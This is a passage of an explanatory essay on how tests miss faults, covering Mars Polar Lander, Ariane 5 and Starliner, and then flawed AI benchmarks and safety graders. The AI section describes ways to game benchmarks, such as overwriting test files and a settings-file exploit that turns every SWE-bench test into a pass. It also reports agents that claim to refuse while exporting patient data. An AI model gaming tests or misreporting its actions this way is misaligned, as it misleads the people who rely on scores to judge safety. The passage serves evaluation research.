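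A full repeat of the test would probably have exposed the fault, though JPL says only that it "might have". At least one false signal would have had to last for two readings, which was probable. The test would also have had to continue to the simulated height of 40 metres, where the software would have sent the command to stop the engines. If it had ended earlier, somebody would have had to notice the signal in the data and understand what it meant. The people who saw the same signal in 1997 did not understand it.

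An engineer accidentally ran the missing test while working on the 2001 lander. He pressed a button that signalled touchdown too early in the simulated descent, then let go when he noticed his mistake. To his surprise, the software later shut down the engines before the landing. An investigation then found the error in the code. Harwood (2000), in *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures*, dates the discovery to January 2000, the month after Mars Polar Lander disappeared. According to CBS News, engineers could have sent Mars Polar Lander a software correction at any time before it arrived if they had known about the problem.

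### How the expert review came to accept the software

The 50 or more experts who reviewed the lander in the autumn of 1999 used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that could cause it. One branch was a premature signal from a touchdown sensor. For each branch, they studied design documents, reviewed the tests and interviewed the people who had built and operated the lander.

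According to JPL, Lockheed Martin's description of the software satisfied the experts on this branch, and they issued their final report on 1 December, two days before the landing. JPL had also appointed a second group, the Red Team, to review the experts' work, and it had presented its final report on 23 November.

The description was presumably sincere. The designers meant the software to ignore signals from above 40 metres, and they had tested it with a failed sensor. But the experts needed evidence of what the code did, and the description was only evidence of what the designers intended. The experts could have asked for the record of a test in which a sensor switched on and off again before the lander reached 40 metres. No such record existed. They could also have asked when the legs had last sprung open with working sensors and the flight software running, and the answer would have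 led them to the unfinished test of June 1998.

Earlier design reviews had raised most of the technical issues that later worried JPL's board. The project formally closed every one of them before launch, but usually based on Lockheed Martin's own answers, without an independent engineer to assess them.

The experts had only about ten weeks between the loss of the orbiter and the arrival of the lander to consider every stage of the descent. They could not examine a spacecraft that was millions of kilometres away, but the software was also available on Earth, and the engineer with the button showed how simple the decisive test was.

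### A backup radio that the tests always switched on correctly

The lander's software contained another fault, unrelated to the crash, that involved the uplink-loss timer. This timer was supposed to activate the lander's spare equipment for receiving commands from Earth if no command arrived for a certain period.

The timer worked properly on the way to Mars. After landing, however, the software checked whether a valid command had arrived since touchdown before it started the countdown. If none had, it skipped the rest of the timer's instructions. If the receiving equipment had failed during the descent, no command could have got through, so the countdown would never have started and the lander would never have switched to the spare.

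Lockheed Martin ran several simulations that continued from the descent into the period after landing. In each one, the testers waited for a successful landing and then sent the lander commands to set up the simulated radio failure. Those commands satisfied the additional check, so the countdown started. The tests showed no problem because the setup had removed the condition that caused the fault.

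A second mistake would have disabled the timer even without the first. The engineers had set the waiting period to 24 hours, but the software restarted the count each time the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long. Correcting only the first mistake would have left the timer broken, and only another test with the actual settings for the surface would have revealed this. JPL found that nobody had tested those settings anywhere.

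The consequences would probably have been limited. Stored instructions were set to switch the lander to its spare equipment at a fixed time, a few days after landing, if it had received nothing from Earth. The switch would not have replaced one of the electronic cards involved, and the lander would have cancelled the instructions if another problem had put it into its protective safe mode first. JPL thought the receiving equipment was unlikely to have failed during the descent.

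The investigators found both mistakes after the lander was lost, when they used a fault tree to decide which parts of the code to examine. JPL recommended drawing up such a tree before planning the tests. For the timer, the tree would have included "receiver fails during descent", and a tester starting from that entry would have had no reason to send a command after the landing.

### How strong the evidence for the crash is

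Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, and searches from orbit found no conclusive trace of it. The case for the engine shutdown therefore rests on tests that engineers ran on the ground.

Engineers worried that the signals from the legs of the lander's engineering model might have changed because the legs had been opened so many times. They used the lander built for 2001 instead, opening its legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In both tests at least one signal lasted more than 20 milliseconds, long enough to be certain to stop the engines.

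It is possible to make a rough estimate from these six signals. By the formula given earlier, their chances of covering two readings are 20%, 100%, 0%, 60%, 20% and 100%, an average of 50%. If each of the three legs independently had a 50% chance, the probability that at least one of them would set its flag is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Six signals are too few for a reliable figure, and the legs may not behave independently. But the result is close to the one Young, who led NASA's independent review, gave reporters. According to Harwood, he said the sensors had tripped in four out of five tests on the 2001 lander. JPL called it "almost a certainty" that at least one leg would have produced a signal the software accepted. That is a little stronger than these numbers alone would support, but JPL also had results from many tests on the engineering model and on the legs that flew, and most of those supported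 the same conclusion.

All of this assumes that the lander was still working when it reached a height of 40 metres. NASA concluded that a premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander reached the powered part of its descent, but without data nobody could tell whether it had.

JPL's board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and rated seven as plausible, meaning that nothing in the design, tests or flight data gave grounds for excluding them. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, by the board's chairman (Casani, 2000), lists them as the engine shutdown, damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid, loss of control through dynamic effects, loss of control from a shifted centre of mass, two kinds of dangerous terrain, and a collision on the ground with the lander's own parachute or shell. Casani called the evidence for the shutdown compelling, but said that no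 flight data corroborated it and that the board could not rule out the other causes.

The dangers on the ground could have destroyed the lander only if it had reached the ground under power, which required that none of its legs had produced a false signal long enough to shut down the engines. Some of these dangers were also improbable. Simulations after the loss put the chance that the parachute and shell had come down close enough to touch the lander at about 1%, and the one large crater in the area covered 5 to 10% of the zone where it might have landed. Events that could have ended the descent earlier, such as a loss of control, are more serious alternatives to the shutdown.

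A possible objection to blaming the lander's touchdown software is that a fault in it cannot explain the loss of the two Deep Space 2 probes at the same time. A single failure could have caused all three losses if the lander had not separated from the stage that carried it to Mars, because the probes would not have separated either. JPL's board examined this possibility closely and could not exclude it, but considered it unlikely because the separation circuits and software had passed extensive tests. The probes had also flown without an adequate test programme, so it would not be a great coincidence if they had failed for reasons unrelated to the lander.

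It is much more certain that the fault existed than that it caused the crash. Engineers reproduced it on the ground and identified the missing line of code. Even if a micrometeoroid destroyed the lander, the software was faulty and the leg test was incomplete.

### Deciding what to test again

NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, states that engineers should rerun a test after correcting a deficiency in it or revising the hardware or software, unless they have a clear rationale for not doing so. The earlier rule from JPL's board allowed no exceptions.

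NASA's version is more practical. Almost every project makes small repairs until shortly before launch and can't restart its test programme after each one. Repeated tests can also wear out the hardware, as the engineers suspected had happened to the legs of the engineering model. But under the exception, anyone who wants to skip a test must justify doing so. In June 1998, that person would have had difficulty explaining why a leg deployment with dead sensors was as good a test as one with working sensors.

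Regression testing, which checks that a change has not damaged something that used to work, covers only part of this. NASA's *SWE-191* requires managers of the agency's software projects to show that defects have not entered software that was already integrated or tested. In June 1998, the engineers changed the lander's wiring but not its touchdown code, which had been wrong from the start. A project could have met the regression requirement and still have launched with the fault, because the repair invalidated an earlier test result without creating a defect.

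The first task after repairing a test is therefore to cancel every earlier result that depended on the faulty part. The June 1998 test had produced two results that depended on the same faulty wiring: no touchdown signal when the legs opened, and none when the technicians pushed on the feet. The engineers repeated only the foot test, because its result had looked wrong, and kept the leg result because it had looked right. A result that people hoped for needs to be cancelled just as much as any other, though they are less likely to think of it.

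The engineers then have to decide how much of the original test to reproduce. Repeating just the moment at which the problem appeared is enough for a simple switch, whose behaviour depends only on its present position. The touchdown software had a memory, so its behaviour at 40 metres depended on what had happened a minute earlier. A valid repeat had to begin before the legs opened and continue, in the right order and without a restart, until engine cut-off was enabled. The timer's behaviour also depended on earlier events, in its case whether a command had arrived after the landing.

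The conditions of the repeated test also matter. NASA's *Test as You Fly, Fly as You Test, and Demonstrate Margin* (2002) calls for ground tests that accurately reflect the planned mission, with some margin, and for carefully assessing every planned departure from it. A tester can apply this by listing everything that will happen only in flight and everything that will happen only in the test. For the lander, the first list would have included the jolt of the legs. For the timer, the second would have included the commands sent after landing. The lists should also include settings. JPL recommended retesting the logic whenever somebody changes a parameter that affects a decision, such as the timer's 24-hour limit.

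If repeating the whole test is too expensive or too hard on the hardware, a smaller test may be enough, provided it includes the suspected cause. The project had recorded the sensors' false signals in 1997. An engineer could have fed a 30-millisecond signal into the touchdown software, let the simulated descent continue to 40 metres and watched for the command to shut down the engines, without moving the lander's legs. The result would have depended on how well the artificial signal matched the real one, but any signal longer than 20 milliseconds would have been good enough.

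## Using a simulator in place of the real part

A simulator imitates a real part or its surroundings. For example, an engineer might feed an artificial leg signal into a lander's software. The test shows how the rest of the system responds to the imitation, but it can't expose a fault inside the real part unless somebody has built the same fault into the simulator.

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996 with a fault in a unit that the main system tests had simulated. Boeing's Starliner capsule flew in 2019 with two software faults. Engineers missed one because they tested with a simulated controller, and the other because they ended a test too early.

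### Why engineers simulate parts of a system

An *emulator* is a simulator of a computer or another electronic unit. It accepts the same commands as the real unit and returns the same kinds of signals, so engineers can connect unmodified flight software to it. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers connect some of the real hardware to a simulation of everything else. According to the textbook *Simulation Engineering*, this lets them run significant parts of the real system under realistic conditions in a controlled environment.

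In a closed-loop test, the simulation reacts to the hardware. For example, a rocket's computer swivels the nozzles, the simulation calculates how the rocket turns, and the next sensor readings reflect the turn. In an open-loop test, engineers feed a fixed series of signals into the hardware and record the output.

Some conditions cannot be produced on the ground. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, notes that no test bench can reproduce a rocket's large accelerations along all three axes. The Ariane 5 project also ran many simulated flights with atmospheric disturbances and equipment failures, which it could hardly have done with real rockets.

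Simulation is safer too. NASA tells its software engineers to try hazardous commands in a simulated environment first, and developers test AI agents in simulated environments partly for the same reason. A deep-space mission may also have only one set of real hardware. NASA's software handbook accepts a high-fidelity simulation as the next best choice when engineers can't use the real platform.

The result of a simulated test applies to the real system only under a certain condition. Suppose that the real part turns an input x into an output f(x), the simulator turns it into g(x), and the rest of the system can tolerate a difference of up to δ. A pass with the simulator carries over to the real part if

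|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x that the part will meet in use

For a part with memory, like the lander's touchdown software, x includes the order and timing of earlier inputs. A simulator can match the real part perfectly in ordinary conditions and still fail this test, because the real part may stop working at an input nobody tried.

### How Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance units

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. It carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and movement. Their design and software were almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

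Each unit ran an alignment routine that gave meaningful results only before lift-off. On Ariane 4 the routine continued after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without realigning the units. Realignment took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its countdown was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

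The routine started its 50-second run three seconds before the ignition command, so it would have ended 47 seconds after the command, or about 40 seconds after lift-off. One of its variables depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this variable from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which holds only values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large 36.7 seconds after the ignition command.

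The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The standby unit gave no protection because it ran the same software, which made the overflow a common-mode error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

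Years earlier, engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and thought these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

That was true on Ariane 4. The variable grew there at a fifth of the rate on Ariane 5, where it overflowed after about 30 seconds. If the growth was steady, 40 seconds on Ariane 4 would equal 8 seconds on Ariane 5, and the variable would have reached only about a quarter of the limit before the routine ended, so Ariane 4's successful flights gave no warning. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

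### Why the system tests left out the real units

The project ran its closed-loop simulations of complete flights with many of the rocket's real components but replaced both inertial units with specially written software modules. It connected a real unit only for some open-loop tests, which checked wiring and basic communication.

The original plan had been different. Engineers were going to connect the real units and replace only the signals from their accelerometers and gyroscopes with artificial ones. In 1992 the project dropped this plan for four reasons:

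- It considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Only a model could simulate the units' failures.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might further reduce precision.

The Lions inquiry accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that testing the units on their own or using them on Ariane 4 had validated them. It thought it better to test the whole system, even with some loss of accuracy, because analysis and computer simulation could show the precision of the guidance separately.

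The second and fourth reasons mattered for steering the rocket accurately but not for finding the overflow. The routine had about ten more seconds to run when the overflow occurred. If the variable grew steadily, the test signals could have understated the velocity by a quarter and still caused the overflow before the routine ended. A discrepancy of a few milliseconds would not have noticeably affected a number that took half a minute to reach its limit. The third reason justified using a model only in the runs that simulated broken units.

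The first reason was wrong. The supplier had tested the units rigorously against environmental stresses, even beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested them with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The system tests included the trajectory but not the real units.

The inquiry concluded that engineers would have exposed the fault if they had tested a single unit on a turntable while feeding in acceleration signals from the predicted flight. It said only that including the units in the system tests "could" have exposed it. That caution seems reasonable, because the result would have depended on how the engineers set up each run.

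After the accident, investigators reproduced the chain of events behind the failure by running the unit's software on an ordinary computer with trajectory data from the flight. A simulation could therefore have revealed the fault before launch if it had included the unit's actual software. The modules in the system tests supplied only the measurements that a working unit would have produced.

### How Starliner flew with a wrong clock and a wrong thruster map

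Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on 20 December 2019 to dock with the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket sets its clock for launch. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020) reports that the capsule instead copied the time nearly 11 hours before launch. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software skipped the engine firing needed to reach a stable orbit because, by its clock, the time for the firing had long passed. Controllers commanded the firing from the ground, but communication problems delayed them, and the capsule used too much fuel to reach the station.

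Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which built the rocket, had tested the launch together. The test used real hardware: Aerospace America reports that Boeing sent electronics boxes loaded with the flight software to Denver. But the engineers ended the run when the capsule separated, before the skipped firing, which was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the problem, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

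Mulholland said the team had divided the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and he denied that anyone had taken shortcuts. The mission's length is a good reason to divide the tests, but not to stop this one at separation, since the next important event was only minutes away. Boeing also tested the later phases, presumably with a clock that the testers had set correctly at the start. If so, the starting conditions of each segment were also a simulation, because they stood in for everything earlier in the flight.

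The clock error led engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit, and they found a second fault. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which then fires thrusters to move away. The module's propulsion controller came from another programme. It needed one "jet map", which matches thrusters and valves to commands, for the complete spacecraft and another for the module alone. SpaceNews reports that the documents describing how the controller connected to the rest of the spacecraft contained only the first. With the wrong map, the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

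When Boeing tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters, so the engineers used an emulator. The emulator also lacked the correct map, and the test showed no problem. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the sequence on it while the spacecraft was in orbit, found the error the emulator had missed, and sent a correction about three hours before landing.

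### What the Starliner review changed

NASA concluded that ground intervention had prevented the loss of the spacecraft in both cases, and that testing had missed the two defects "despite their detectability". In March 2020 its joint review with Boeing listed 61 corrective actions for the software faults. One called for emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues", according to NASA's summary.

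The total rose to 80 after the review also covered the communication problem. *CST-100 Update* (2020), a copy of NASA's announcement, lists 21 of them under testing and simulation. These include closing gaps in the simulators and running a complete rehearsal before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Another 35 concern processes and operations, such as who must attend reviews of test data. The full list is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely an emulator has to match the real part.

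Boeing held its first such rehearsal in April 2021. SciTechDaily's *Boeing’s Starliner Completes Full Space Station Mission Simulation* (2021), a NASA text, describes a five-day run from 26 hours before launch to shutdown after landing. The run took place mainly in an electronics and software laboratory, with simulated sensor data.

A rehearsal like this can catch a wrong clock, but it is a poor way to find an overheating thruster, because a simulated thruster overheats only if its designers include heat in the model. Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed flights, and five thrusters failed as it approached the station on its first flight with astronauts, in 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed.

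### Which parts a tester may simulate

Both the inertial units and the propulsion controller came from other vehicles. An inherited part's good record covers only the conditions of its previous use, and the new vehicle may impose others. People are still tempted to simulate such a part because they consider it proven. A tester who can include only a few real parts should therefore give some priority to inherited ones that will operate in new conditions.

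The tester should also replace as little of each part as possible. No ground test could accelerate Ariane 5's inertial units as a launch would, so the accelerometers' signals had to be simulated, but the rest of each unit, including all its software, could have stayed in the test. Lions describes two ways to do this. One is to put the units on a three-axis turntable, which moves the gyroscopes, and simulate only the accelerometers' signals electronically. This is accurate but expensive. The cheaper method, which the project had originally chosen, simulates the signals of both the gyroscopes and the accelerometers.

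A fast software model suits thousands of runs with varying winds, and it lets testers simulate a part's failure without damaging hardware. A few runs with the real part can then show whether it works with the rest of the system over a complete mission. The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Vehicle Testbeds and Simulators Taxonomy and Development Guide* (2010) recommends matching the fidelity of simulators and hardware testbeds to the needs of each stage of a programme.

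### How to check the simulator against the real part

NASA requires its project managers to use "validated and accredited" simulations when they qualify flight software or equipment. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) governs how engineers develop and verify simulations. The basic check is to give the simulator and the real part the same inputs and compare the outputs.

The choice of inputs matters more than their number. They should cover every mode in which the part will work, the extremes of the expected range and some values beyond them. For Starliner, engineers could have checked whether the simulator and the real controller opened the same valves, first with the spacecraft complete and then with the service module alone. The second comparison would probably have revealed the fault, since repeating the sequence with the real controller revealed it during the flight. For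 Ariane 5, one comparison at the velocities reached 30 seconds into the new trajectory would have been more useful than many at the velocities of Ariane 4.

How closely a simulator must match the real part depends on the purpose of the test. A slightly inaccurate model of an inertial unit may be useless for measuring guidance errors but good enough to show whether the main computer can handle the loss of a unit. "High fidelity" therefore means little until someone specifies which behaviour the simulator reproduces and how closely.

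This comparison needs the real part for only a short time. If the part is unavailable for the main test, engineers can record its responses beforehand or repeat the most important sequences when it comes back. They should also repeat the comparison after changing either the part or the simulator. Testers can add a positive control by deliberately swapping two thrusters in the software's map. If the emulator test still passes, it cannot detect mapping errors.

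### How to find assumptions that the simulator and the design share

Engineers often build a simulator from the real part's specification, so it can have the same omission as the software under test, as Mars Polar Lander's unit tests did. Boeing's emulator may be another example, since it lacked the map that was missing from the interface documents. Engineers can avoid this by basing the simulator on measurements of the real part, or by recording the source of each important property so that a reviewer can see which ones rest on a document alone.

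The Lions inquiry recommended identifying every implicit assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive from equipment, and comparing each one with the equipment's limits. It also recommended that each critical device come with a statement of its limits. For the inertial units, this would have included the highest horizontal velocity the alignment routine could handle, which an engineer could have compared with the planned trajectory without running a simulation.

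This method depends on people knowing that a limit exists. Ariane's engineers knew about the unprotected variables, but they did not record in the source code why they had left them unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find the explanation among the project's many documents. The inquiry therefore asked for external reviewers who would examine the arguments themselves, not just confirm that checks had been done.

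When a test is divided into segments, each boundary needs the same scrutiny. Testers should start each segment from the conditions in which the previous one actually ended, including clocks, stored flags and settings. If Boeing's launch test had included the early reading of the rocket's clock, and the test of the next phase had started with the capsule's clock reading from the end of the launch test, the engines would not have fired in that second test and somebody would have had to find out why.

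## Checking the tasks and the scoring of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is also a test instrument, and a mistake in it can produce a false pass, just as a misplaced lens or a miswired sensor can. It consists mostly of software and text, so checking it usually takes far less work than remeasuring an optical device. Researchers who checked widely used evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found errors in most of those they examined.

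### The parts of the instrument

The *tasks* are the problems or requests that the model receives. The *environment* is whatever the model can act on, such as a copy of a software project or a mock shop website. A program called a *harness* sends the model the task, carries out its commands and ends the run at a set limit. *Elicitation* is the testers' effort to draw out the model's abilities, for example by trying several prompts. The grader marks each answer or action, and a *pass threshold* turns the marks into a verdict.

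Each part can cause a false pass or its opposite, a false fail, which denies the model credit that it deserves.

| Part | Fault that causes a false pass | Fault that causes a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Some requests are impossible, and a model that does nothing gets credit for them | The description omits a requirement that hidden tests enforce |
| Environment | The model can reach the answers or the test files | A website has changed since the testers wrote the task |
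| Harness | It offers only a chat window, although users will give the model tools | It stops the run before the model can submit an answer |
| Elicitation | Testers try one weak prompt, and a dangerous ability stays hidden | The prompt pushes the model into an action it would not take in normal use |
| Grader | It accepts an apology as a refusal after the model has done the harm | It rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format |
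| Pass threshold | Only the most explicit harm counts, so partial help passes | Harmless material on the same topic counts as harm |

Some of these settings can cause false fails. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, describes a limit of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model gets zero points if it reaches the limit without submitting an answer, or if its answer, which must be a small program, takes more than 30 seconds to run. To avoid some of these false fails, the harness forces the model to submit once it has used 660,000 tokens.

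Setting a scoring threshold also involves judgment. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI models that use tools, an AI grader rates the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. A response can score 3 just by including content related to the request without the necessary precautions. The study therefore also calculates its results with a threshold of 4, to show how much they depend on the threshold.

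The danger of rejecting a correct answer depends on how the score is used. If a company wants to know whether a model can repair software, a test that rejects correct repairs makes the model look worse than it is, but doesn't lead anyone to certify something unsafe. But developers also use such scores to judge whether a model is too weak to be dangerous. A low score then counts as a pass, so the same error can make a dangerous model appear safe.

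### Audits that found tests rejecting correct work

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had already checked the problems, selecting them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates that were each reviewed by three software engineers.

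OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, published in February. The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific code details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

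These percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed only these problems would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have been caused by these faulty problems. Someone who saw progress slowing near 80% could easily have concluded that the models were reaching their limit, when the test was limiting their scores.

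The same audit found an error that pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it.

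The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so they were likely to find tests that rejected correct work and unlikely to find tests that accepted bad work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that did look for bad work that passed, and found incorrect repairs had passed in 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but the audit mainly found tests that rejected correct solutions.

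OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task) investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate is about 30%.

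Many of these faults again caused false fails, through overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions. But some tests checked too little and let unfinished repairs pass, which is the type of error that matters most to anyone who relies on a pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes could have come from tests that checked too little, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark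 because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

FrontierMath had a simpler kind of fault, errors in the problems themselves. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the findings, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. So on balance the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, and anyone who had used the old scores to show that AI was still weak at research mathematics would have been too reassured.

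### Benchmarks that an idle agent can pass

τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks whether the booking database has stayed the same. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o, which actually tried to help the customers, scored 35%.

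This is a false pass in the strict sense, since the idle agent can't read a ticket rule. uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's software page, says the researchers have since released a correction. Scores published before the correction remain ambiguous, since a model could earn the same point by understanding the rule or by failing to act.

The team examined ten popular benchmarks for agents and found seven in which success did not reliably require the skill in question. Seven also had graders that did not reliably recognise success. The researchers measured the effect of several faults:

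| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | An idle agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, paid software work | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 percentage points too high |
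| WebArena, tasks on websites | The grader ignores wrong additions to a right answer and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 percentage points too low |

SWE-Lancer's test files were in a password-protected archive, but the archive format lets anyone list and replace the files without the password. An agent could swap each test for one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1.

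Wang and colleagues automated the search for such faults. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. It found ways to exploit all ten benchmarks in the study and achieved almost perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only nine lines of code. The grader runs the hidden tests in the same place as the model's own files, and the test software automatically loads a certain settings file if it finds one, so a model can supply one that changes every result to a pass.

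An exploit of this kind shows that a system can get a high score without skill, but not that any published score came about this way, so dismissing all ten benchmarks would be going too far. The faults can also often be repaired. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

### Graders that mistake a refusal for safe behaviour

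Safety evaluations often measure how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. This makes sense for a chatbot because, as *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out, if the danger lies in a text, declining to write it prevents the harm. But an agent can write a refusal and carry out the request anyway.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in imitation workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company and a law firm, and collected 17,420 usable runs. The models had tools for tasks such as searching records. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, while its commands retrieved patient data and exported a document. All six models produced such cases, and 219 remained even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised.

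The method probably makes some of these cases look worse than they were. The researchers judged refusal by the model's last message, after it had finished using its tools. A model that broke the rule by opening a forbidden file, but then declined to pass on its contents, would count as refusing in words and violating in action.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how much a chat-only test can miss. They gave five openly available models the same harmful requests with and without tools, and counted

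D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe action with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

The share of requests that a model refused in chat but acted on unsafely when it had tools ranged from 10% to 52%. The worst result came from Qwen3-14B, which refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat and took an unsafe action on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools. Those 150 or so requests would have been wrongly counted as passes in a safety report based on the chat test. Some of the difference may come from wording, because the requests in the versions with tools also named the tools.

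Command R 7B, the model with the lowest D, was less safe than it looked. It used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but each time it did, the action was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Much of its apparent safety came from doing little, as with the idle airline agent. A later version that is better at using tools could do more harm even if its tendency to refuse harmful requests had not changed.

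A score can also mislead if it ignores when the agent refused. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, marks a run as refused if a refusal appears at any point, even after the agent has used its tools. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent did harm before refusing, so readers also need AgentHarm's main measure, a separate harm score. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a separate label, "Late Refusal", for runs in which the agent does harm and then stops. If an agent refuses a task it could have done safely, SABER counts the agent as incapable and gives it no credit for safety.

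Researchers disagree about how to score answers that make no sense. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its AI graders to mark incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests models in African languages, does not accept incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour. The first rule is reasonable for counting harmful answers, because gibberish harms nobody. The AfriGuard rule is safer for certifying a model, because a model that produces gibberish in Yoruba hasn't shown that it would refuse, and it may start to comply once it learns the language better.

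The graders in *When Safety Speaks a Language* agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. If the human labelers scored incoherent answers by the same rule as the graders, this agreement is not evidence that the rule is right.

AI graders can also respond to the tone of an answer. Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology usually accompanies a safe answer, and a grader may treat the apology as proof that the answer is safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) added apologies and other such features to answers and concluded that AI safety graders were not robust to them. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), one grader missed 6% of harmful outputs at first and 90% after the researchers altered the outputs.

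### Three readings from one set of runs

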